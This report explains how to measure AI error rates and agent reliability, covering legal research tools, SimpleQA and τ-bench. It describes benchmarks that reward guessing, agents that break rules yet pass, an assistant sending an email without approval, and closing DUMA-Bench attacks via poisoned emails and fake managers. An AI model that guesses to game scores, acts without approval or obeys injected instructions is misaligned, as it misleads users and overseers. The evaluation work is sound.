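The companies used "hallucination" in narrower senses. LexisNexis' promise covered linked citations and, read most narrowly, it holds if every link leads to a real document. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another meant answers that sound plausible but are completely false.

The narrowest definition of an error leaves out false answers that cite real cases. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case that another judge had decided.

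The article doesn't report how many of the errors were false statements, unsupported citations or invented sources, so nobody can recalculate the rates exactly from its tables. Of the 20 errors it explains in detail, none involves an invented case, and only one involves an invented legal text, a paragraph that Westlaw attributed to the federal bankruptcy rules. Most of the others misstate a real source. For example, Westlaw cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of what the Court decided.

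The researchers chose these 20 as illustrations, so 1 in 20 is not an estimate of the rate for invented sources alone, but that rate was probably far below 17%. Even the full set of labels might not show that rate, because the scorers did not apply their label for invented sources to incorrect answers. A false answer that cited an invented case would look like any other false answer.

The error rate can vary widely depending on what counts as an error. Suppose reviewers check 200 of the company assistant's answers. Two are false and cite documents that don't exist, 16 are false and cite real documents, and 12 are true but cite documents that don't support them.

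| What counts as an error | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented sources only | 2 of 200 | 1% |
| False statements only | 18 of 200 | 9% |
| False statements and unsupported citations | 30 of 200 | 15% |

A supplier who reports an error rate of 1% and a reviewer who reports 15% may agree about every answer and differ only in what they count as an error. The company should use the broad definition for its headline rate, because staff rely on the citations to check the answers. It should also keep separate counts for its engineers, because a program can remove citations to documents that don't exist, but the other errors require better retrieval or a better model.

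### Checking against the world or against the files

An answer is factual if it is true. Computer scientists call an answer grounded if it agrees with the documents the system received, even if those documents are wrong or out of date. Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" more strictly and require the source to be valid law that applies to the question.

In a trial question before the main evaluation, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test as the current standard for abortion restrictions. It linked to a real case that was still valid and did describe the test, but the Supreme Court had abandoned that test in 2022. The answer was therefore false, even though it was grounded in the computer scientists' sense.

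The same thing can happen with company files. For example, the current handbook might give sixteen weeks of parental leave while an old edition, still in the document store, gives fourteen.

| | Cited document supports the answer | Cited document doesn't support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | Sixteen weeks, citing the current handbook | Sixteen weeks, citing the travel policy |
| False | Fourteen weeks, citing the old handbook | Twenty weeks, citing the current handbook |

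Groundedness is the better routine measure for an assistant that answers from company files. The company's documents contain the answers to most of the questions staff ask, and a reviewer can compare an answer with a passage in a minute or two. But the reviewer should use the document currently in force, even if the assistant retrieved a different one, or an answer that matches an outdated document will pass. Someone who knows the subject should separately check answers to questions that the files can't settle, such as the legal minimum for leave.

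Checking answers only against the retrieved documents would also miss errors from some causes more often than others. Magesh and colleagues judged that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's errors, and faulty reasoning to 61% of Westlaw's. The check would probably catch many of Westlaw's errors, but it could pass an answer from Lexis+ AI that accurately summarised the wrong document.

Software can do part of this work. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic methods at Thomson Reuters' own laboratory. Magesh and colleagues rejected automated scoring for their study because a program may mistake a court's passing remark for its ruling, and because the reason an answer is wrong often lies outside the cited document. A staff handbook raises fewer of these problems, but the company should still measure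 an automated judge's error rates against human labels.

### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool. Critics pointed out that this compared LexisNexis' main research product with a Thomson Reuters product limited to practical guides. According to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company then granted access. The Westlaw tool answered about 42% of questions accurately, twice the share for Ask Practical Law AI, but it also made about twice as many errors.

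LexisNexis told LawSites that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate and that the researchers had taken a "wider position" on what counts as a hallucination. In its own post, the company said it had promised hallucination-free linked citations, "not perfection". Magesh and colleagues answer that, by this standard, a tool that linked every answer to the same famous case would count as free of hallucinations. Their reply is convincing on the definition, because lawyers cite a case to support a claim. LexisNexis nevertheless used the study as advertising in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three Times the Rate of Thomson Reuters Product*, which relied on the comparison with Ask Practical Law AI that critics had called unfair.

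Thomson Reuters objected to the study's questions, saying they included types it rarely or never saw. It reported accuracy of about 90% in internal tests based on how customers use the product. Magesh and colleagues agree that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use. They chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, and only the vendors know what customers ask.

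The published counts allow a partial check of this objection. Westlaw's lowest error rate in any category was 17%, on factual recall, so no mix of the four categories would have produced a rate of 10%. But that 17% comes from only 30 questions, and customers' questions may be easier than the study's within each category. The objection could explain some of the difference, but the company would have to publish its questions and scoring rules to show how much.

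LexisNexis also said that it had released an improved version in late April 2024. The researchers accept that their results don't cover it.

### Later tests

In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published another comparison of legal research tools, *VLAIR* (2025). Law firms supplied 200 research questions, the products answered them in July 2025, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. Three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools' main advantage was the quality of their sources, which was graded separately and averaged six points higher than ChatGPT's, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed it.

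The remaining 20% or so could include points lost for incomplete or missing answers, so it is not a confabulation rate. The results may also overstate the products' performance, because Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing, so the test provides no updated rates for Lexis+ AI or Westlaw.

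Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* looks at general models instead of legal products. It concludes that free and low-cost models are probably not improving on legal questions. AI agents that check citations are getting better but still make mistakes.

In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave the old figures of 17% to 33% as the rate at which legal research systems hallucinate. But LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the study covered older versions.

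### Court filings with invented citations

LLRX also describes *United States v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool. The brief cited real authorities, but in April 2026 the court held that this did not excuse the lawyer. Counting only invented cases would have recorded no error in that brief. The decision shows that a serious failure can still reach a court, but one case can't show how often the tool fails.

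Even thousands of court cases can't show how often legal research tools make errors. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-generated errors, usually fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the list had 712 decisions in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, according to Vaquill AI (2026).

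The total tripled in under ten months, but the error rate may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Lawyers and people representing themselves may have used AI more often, opponents may have checked citations more carefully, or judges may have become more willing to write about the problem. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI. The 2,184 cases would be about 11% of 20,000 such filings, but only about 0.01% of 20 million. Stanford HAI reported in November 2026 that more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI use. That suggests many filings involve AI, but the finding covers only two counties, and signs of use aren't proof.

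The numerator is incomplete too. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes Charlotin's warning that the list does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in filings. An error enters the list only if someone notices it and a court addresses it in a decision. Some entries may not involve AI. On one Friday in March 2026, six US courts issued opinions noting fake citations or quotations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026) says AI was the likely cause in all six, but that people could have made the mistakes themselves.

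Some errors are also easier to detect than others. An opponent who can't find a case will soon suspect that it doesn't exist, while a real case that doesn't support the argument may go unnoticed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records fabricated and misrepresented material separately, but the proportions of each depend on what courts caught as well as what the tools produced.

The list is still useful as a source of examples. A law firm could turn the recorded errors into test questions to see whether its own tool repeats them. The company can do the same with wrong answers that staff report. It shouldn't use the number of reports as its confabulation rate, because that number would also fall if staff stopped checking the assistant's citations.

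## How declining to answer changes a confabulation rate

An assistant can lower its confabulation rate by answering fewer questions, without getting better at its work. Researchers call it an abstention when a system declines to answer or says it doesn't know. Magesh and colleagues, for example, didn't count a legal tool's refusals as errors.

Abstaining is often the right response. When the assistant can't find the rule on parental leave, the employee has to call the personnel department if it says "I don't know", but a confident "twenty weeks" could do him far more harm. However, readers can't interpret a confabulation rate unless they know how often the system abstained and whether the total includes abstentions.

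### One test, three confabulation rates

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible while giving few wrong answers. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI post accompanying a paper of the same name, compares two OpenAI models on this test. Both models are out of date, but the comparison still illustrates the problem clearly. The last two rows below can be calculated from the first three.

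| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of responses that were not correct | 33% | 99% |

If c, w and a are the shares of questions that a model gets right, gets wrong and declines, the three confabulation rates are

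w, w / (c + w) and w / (w + a)

Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 26 wrong answers. Its confabulation rate is 26/100 over all questions, 26/48 over the questions it attempted, and 26/78 over the questions it did not answer correctly. o4-mini's accuracy was two points higher, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The rate over all questions helps a company decide whether to release an assistant. Multiplying it by the number of questions staff ask gives the number of wrong answers they will receive. OpenAI's post calls this rate the error rate, and Magesh and colleagues used it for legal tools.

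The rate over attempted answers shows how much staff can trust an answer they already have. Anyone reading an answer from gpt-5-thinking-mini knows that the model didn't abstain, so the relevant figure is 54%, not 26%. The 2024 paper that introduced SimpleQA reports the share of attempted answers that are correct, which is the complement of this rate.

The confabulation rate over responses that were not correct shows what a system does when it doesn't know the answer, which is useful for choosing a model or rewriting an assistant's instructions. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes this version as the "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall, and also includes partial answers in the denominator.

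The choice of denominator can change which model looks more reliable. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported each model's accuracy and hallucination rate at the test's launch. The other two rates below are calculated from those figures, ignoring partial answers.

| | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 39% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 49% | 22% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 56% | 58% |
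| Wrong, as a share of responses that were not correct | 81% | 26% |

Haiku and GPT-5 were about equally likely to be wrong when they gave an answer. Haiku's published hallucination rate was a third of GPT-5's because Haiku declined most of the questions it couldn't answer.

The published rate can also make a model that knows very little look good. In autumn 2026, the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, from a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model that small can store few facts, so it probably got this rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

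The same rate can sound alarming for a model that knows a lot. In spring 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 was right on 57% of questions and had a net score of 20 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). The model was therefore wrong on 37% of all questions, or 86% of the 43% that it didn't get right. A director who read "hallucination rate: 86%" would probably conclude that 86% of the model's answers were false, so this version of the rate fails the communicable test.

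### Why scoring only right answers rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep confabulating partly because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero.

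Suppose a test asks for 10,000 birthdays that a model hasn't learned and gives one point for each correct answer. A model that guesses a date each time will be right about once in 365 attempts, so it scores about 27 points and gives more than 9,900 false dates. It still ranks above a model that declines to answer every time, which scores zero.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing false statements.

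Kalai and colleagues also explain why models produce false answers. Facts that recur in the training text, such as the capitals of countries, are easy to learn. A birthday that appears only once follows no pattern from which a model could infer it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model will confabulate on at least 20% of birthdays after the first stage of training. Later training should replace these guesses with abstentions, but benchmarks that reward guessing discourage this.

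*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, adds an experiment with four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that this cut wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%. It also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. The other three models lost accuracy too, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy would have rejected the change.

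The experiment shows clearly what accuracy rewards. It didn't test how often developers reject such changes, or whether users would receive fewer false answers if leaderboards changed their scoring, though those steps in the argument are plausible.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

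p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold t, the tester sets L / (1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70% the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining are worth the same. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, and so does the 2026 version.)

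Applying the rule to the two SimpleQA results gives the following scores per 100 questions.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 | 0 |

o4-mini leads only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04 points, so almost any penalty reverses the ranking. If the penalty is 1 point or more, a model that never answered would score higher than both models.

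These scores are slightly unfair, because neither model was told that wrong answers would be penalized. Kalai and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then decline to answer, rather than guess, when wrong answers are penalized.

Telling GPT-5-mini to guess greatly increased its confabulation rate when Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. Without instructions about when to guess, GPT-5-mini was wrong on 20.8% of questions and declined 63.2%. When told to make its best guess, it was wrong on 76.7% and declined 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. A confabulation rate therefore describes a model under particular instructions. A company should measure its assistant's rate with the instructions that staff will use, and measure it again whenever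 those instructions change.

### Who sets the threshold

Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does. This depends on the question, the application and the users, so a single threshold may not suit every question. They point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. But they argue that a benchmark can use any threshold, even an arbitrary one, as long as it tells the model what the threshold is. One model could then do best at every threshold, whereas a model that can't see the threshold has to compromise between possible thresholds.

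A company has to choose a confidence threshold that suits its own work, which it can do by comparing the effects of a right answer and a wrong answer with those of an abstention. Suppose a right answer about leave saves an employee ten minutes of asking the personnel department, while a wrong one takes 30 minutes to sort out. The penalty for a wrong answer is 30/10, or 3, so the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a wrong answer about dismissal took 15 hours to sort out, and a right one still saved ten minutes, the penalty would be 90 and the threshold about 99%.

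The net score in AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each wrong answer, which implies a threshold of 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider this penalty better than none but not right for every use. A 50% threshold would be far too low for the company's questions about dismissal.

Another objection is that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use in this respect. The company can partly address this by putting a threshold in the assistant's standing instructions, so staff don't have to state one.

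A model may not follow the stated threshold. In the 2026 experiment, the four models generally abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, worse than if they had declined every question, even though the instructions included the scoring rule. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier training method failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds, and proposes a new method to do this.

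The company can check whether a confidence threshold works without asking the assistant how confident it is. If the instructions set a threshold of 75% and the assistant follows it, fewer than 25% of its attempted answers should be wrong in a large enough test. Raising the threshold to 90% should increase abstentions and bring the error rate below 10%. If neither the abstention rate nor the error rate changes, the instruction isn't working.

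Some tests instead require a percentage with each answer and measure calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain that this can't replace a confabulation rate, because a model that gives only false answers, each with 0% confidence, has no calibration error.

Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained also leaves out hedged answers, such as "probably sixteen weeks, but check the handbook". The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and also that some errors are worse than others. The company should decide before the test how to score a hedge. A reasonable rule is to count a false answer as wrong even if it comes with a warning, because some staff will ignore the warning.

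Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, and penalising errors makes OpenAI's newer model look better in the SimpleQA comparison. This doesn't affect the validity of the derivation, but it may have influenced the choice of example.

### Rates for models in late 2026

Recent results use different denominators, and some sources don't give one. In the table below, "calculated" marks rates worked out from published figures rather than stated in the source.

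| Test | Model | Share wrong | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 12%, calculated | All questions |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 57%, calculated | Responses that were not correct |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | Responses that were not correct |
| OpenAI's internal test | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | Unclear |
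| OpenAI's internal test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | Unclear |
| Anthropic's multilingual test, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 12.1% | All questions |
| Anthropic's multilingual test, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 27%, calculated | Attempted answers |

The first three rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October revision that removed questions most models could already answer. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, so it was wrong on about 12%. On the older, easier set, Fable 5.1 was right on 67% and had a net score of 43, so it was wrong on about 24%.

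The denominator of a confabulation rate matters to a buyer comparing Fable 5.2 with the Gemini 4 models. Each Gemini model's rate is 4% of the responses that weren't correct, so it was wrong on at most 4% of all questions. Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12%. But Fable 5.2 also has the three highest net scores, all at least 64, so the Gemini models were right on at most about two thirds of questions. A company that wants as many answers as possible would prefer Fable 5.2, while one that cares most about avoiding wrong answers might prefer Gemini.

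OpenAI's figures are harder to use. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's confabulation rate in the launch announcement went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version, setup and run. That explanation is reasonable, but a variation of a few points is as large as Astra's whole rate.

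Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't calculate a confidence interval. OpenAI's figures suggest that Astra confabulates less than Sol, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many wrong answers a company would see.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered "Unsure" to 55.2% of the questions and had the lowest share of wrong answers among the models compared. The notes call the model well calibrated, but these figures alone don't establish that. More than a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong, and whether that is acceptable depends on the threshold.

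### Users' questions and difficult questions

Developers sometimes also report rates on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from December 2025, on prompts that mirrored real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access found that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

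The second rate is higher because an answer that makes more claims has more chances to be wrong, as with the legal tools. It is also more useful to staff, who act on whole answers. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a commentary on the release, repeats another figure for the same model, an average of 10.9%, and notes that the rate fell with web browsing switched on. A reader could therefore find 0.8%, 5.8% and 10.9% for one model.

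Rates on difficult questions are usually higher because test designers choose questions that models get wrong. For example, OpenAI built some of its safety tests for GPT-6 Astra from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

Suppose the company's assistant is wrong on 30% of hard questions and 1% of easy ones. If 5% of the questions staff ask are hard, its error rate in ordinary use is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2.5%. The 30% figure is better for comparing models, because a hard test reveals differences with fewer questions. The 2.5% figure is better for predicting how many wrong answers staff will get.

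Some developers report only the change from an earlier model. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. That could be a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 1% to 0.475%, and a hospital would treat those two results very differently.

OpenAI also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Such conversations are good test material but, like jailbreaks written to defeat earlier models, can exaggerate progress. Suppose a model gets a type of question wrong half the time, and testers collect only the cases in which it failed. If they ask the same model those questions again, it will fail on about half of them, an apparent improvement of 50% with no change in the model. To avoid this, testers should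 rerun the old model on the collected questions when they test the new one.

### The smallest honest report

A company needs to report at least the confabulation rate over all questions, the abstention rate and the source of the questions. Readers can work out the other versions of the rate from the first two, as long as every response is right, wrong or an abstention. They need the source to know whether the figures describe ordinary use or a deliberately hard test.

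The abstentions need a quick review. The assistant is right to decline if the company has no rule on a subject. But if the rule is in the handbook, the assistant has failed to help, and an engineer may need to fix the search.

For the company's assistant, the report might read: "In October we checked 200 randomly chosen staff questions. The assistant gave a wrong or unsupported answer to 12 (6%) and declined to answer 30 (15%)." A reader deciding how far to trust an answer can work out that 12 of the 170 answers given, or about 7%, were wrong or unsupported.

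## Adherence to intended behaviour over repeated trials

The adherence rate is the share of tasks in which a system does what its written rules require and nothing they forbid. The assistant failed when it sent the invoice reminder without approval, but only because the company had a written rule about drafts. An instruction such as "be professional" is too vague for measuring adherence, because two reviewers could read the same email and disagree about whether it complied.

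### From a rule to a database check

Suppose the company also has an assistant that handles customers' refunds. One rule entitles customers to a refund within 30 days, and another prohibits refunds after that without a manager's approval. To test whether the assistant follows the second rule, an engineer fills a copy of the order database with invented orders, has test customers ask for refunds, and compares the refund log with what the rules require.

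| Days since delivery | Manager's approval | Correct entry in the refund log |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | One refund |
| 30 | None | One refund |
| 31 | None | No refund |
| 45 | None, but the customer claims that a manager agreed by phone | No refund |
| 45 | On record | One refund |

To write these cases, the company has to settle questions the rule leaves open, such as whether the 30 days start at purchase or delivery and whether a customer's word counts as approval. An assistant that refuses every request will fail the cases in which a refund is due.

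A program can check the log instantly, regardless of how the assistant words its replies. But the log must record times as well as amounts, or a refund that a manager approved an hour too late will look correct. The program also can't tell from the log whether the assistant promised a refund it never issued.

### The original τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if the return is the only change to the database and its messages contain the figures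 54.04 and 41.64.

The check works only if each task has a single correct outcome. The researchers therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked the tasks that rarely succeeded for ambiguous instructions.

Even so, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass after breaking a rule, for example by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. A check of the final state would also miss that the company's invoice reminder was sent without approval, since the sent email looks the same whether or not anyone approved the draft.

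The success rate also measures more than obedience to rules. The researchers examined 36 failures by GPT-4o, the best model at the time. In 55% of them, the model entered or gave wrong details, and in 19% it left part of the request undone. Only 25% were wrong decisions, a category that includes misunderstood rules.

Deleting the policy document only lowered GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks from 61.2% to 56.8%, so common sense was enough for most of its successes. On airline tasks, which have less intuitive rules, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The company could run the same control by removing the refund rules from its assistant's instructions. If the score hardly changes, the test barely measures whether the assistant follows those rules.

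### Success in every trial

Yao and colleagues define pass^k as the probability that a system succeeds in all of k independent trials of the same task, averaged across tasks. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

If a task has n trials and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Suppose the refund assistant handles a late request correctly in 8 of 10 trials, and the company wants pass^4. There are C(10, 4) = 210 ways to choose four trials, and C(8, 4) = 70 of them contain only successes. The estimate is 70/210, or 0.33, although the single-trial rate is 0.80.

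Raising 0.80 to the fourth power would give 0.41, but this method overestimates on average. The 0.80 is an estimate, and an overestimate raises the fourth power by more than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

Programmers often use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With only two failures in ten trials, any four trials must include a success, so pass@4 is 1. This measure suits a programmer who can test four versions of some code and keep one that works, but not a customer service system, where each customer gets only one attempt and the next customer with the same request should get the same treatment.

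Assistants with the same average can differ greatly in consistency.

| | 80% chance of success on every task | Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Single trial | 80% | 80% |
| pass^4 | 41% | 80% |
| pass@4 | 99.8% | 80% |

An assistant that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that is equally likely to fail on any task, because the company can pass the tasks it fails on to a person. GPT-4o was between these extremes. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every retail task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time.

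The right k depends on how often the same situation recurs. If about eight customers a month ask for a late refund, pass^8 estimates the chance that all eight get the right decision. Estimating pass^k requires at least k trials per task, and preferably more. In 2024 one retail conversation cost about 61 cents, including the simulated customer, so ten trials of all 115 tasks would have cost about $700.

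### Later versions and current scores

Researchers have since extended τ-bench in several ways. τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks and lets the customer act on the system too, as happens in technical support (*MUA-RL*, 2025). τ-trait has 218 tasks that vary the customer's personality (*CAST*, 2026). A banking version with 97 tasks leaves the policy out of the agent's instructions, so the agent has to find the relevant rules.

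The banking version is far from saturation, where scores are too close to the limit to separate systems. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reported in July that frontier models succeeded on around 25% of these tasks in a single trial. Even with the necessary documents in the instructions, the best model reached only about 40%. These figures predate GPT-6, so current models may do better. Separating similar models would still take repeated trials or more tasks, because a score of 25% on 97 tasks has a margin of error of almost 9 percentage points either way by the usual formula.

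τ²-bench can still reveal inconsistency, at least in models below the frontier. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ran GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 50 times on each of 200 tasks. Depending on the model, between 94 and 123 tasks had both successes and failures. The researchers had used the Qwen model to select the 200 tasks from 278, so the proportion could be different in the full set.

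Small gaps between models' τ²-bench scores may come from the test settings. The official code deletes a model's earlier reasoning during a conversation. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) found that deleting it lowered scores by 3 to 5 points compared with keeping the reasoning from the latest turn. A buyer should ignore a gap of that size unless both models used the same setting.

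The original airline tasks are no longer reliable for comparing models. A 2025 review by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so an agent that followed every rule could still fail.

### The Princeton case for more measures

Pass^k still reduces an agent's behaviour to success or failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics in four dimensions, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

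| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Success despite tool faults; despite new data formats; despite reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration; discrimination (higher confidence in successes than in failures); Brier score, which combines the two |
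| Safety | How often does it break constraints, and how badly? | Compliance; severity of violations |

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 airline tasks without known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and files. Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats and introduced tool faults.

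Reliability rose much less than accuracy. The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and compliance improved noticeably, but agents still often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The definition of consistency may explain part of this gap. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency therefore falls from 0.64 to 0, although customers are better off. Rabanser and colleagues chose such measures to separate reliability from accuracy. For deciding whether to release an agent, pass^k is more useful because an agent that always fails scores 0.

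In March 2026 the same researchers sent NIST Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on the 14 models they had tested by then. They asked NIST to recommend repeated runs, separate scores for each dimension, and reports on the severity of failures. They argued that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough if a person checks its work, but not if it acts alone. They also pointed out that errors in answer keys make agents look overconfident, because correct answers given with high confidence are marked wrong.

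These are good reasons to measure more before launch, but weaker ones for tracking all twelve metrics every month. Most of the models already scored near the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed, so those two metrics would rarely change a decision. The order of actions matters to an auditor but hardly to a customer. Rabanser and colleagues call their choice of metrics subjective and advise practitioners to examine the ones most relevant to their application.

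The company could run the full set once and then track pass^k and the number of severe violations. Pass^k already partly measures sensitivity to wording, because the simulated customer phrases the same request differently in each trial.

Severe violations should be counted separately. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters, but their safety score has a similar weakness. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that commits a minor violation (weight 0.25) in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, while one that commits a severe violation (weight 1) in 2% of tasks scores 0.98 and so appears safer.

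### Adherence under attack

Rabanser and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, September 2026) added them to τ²-bench and reported both attack success rates and pass^k. It tested 14 models on 35 tasks, with attacks such as poisoned emails and callers who pose as managers. In the refund tasks, a program reads the refund log and fails the agent if any refund went to an unverified customer, whatever the agent said in the conversation.

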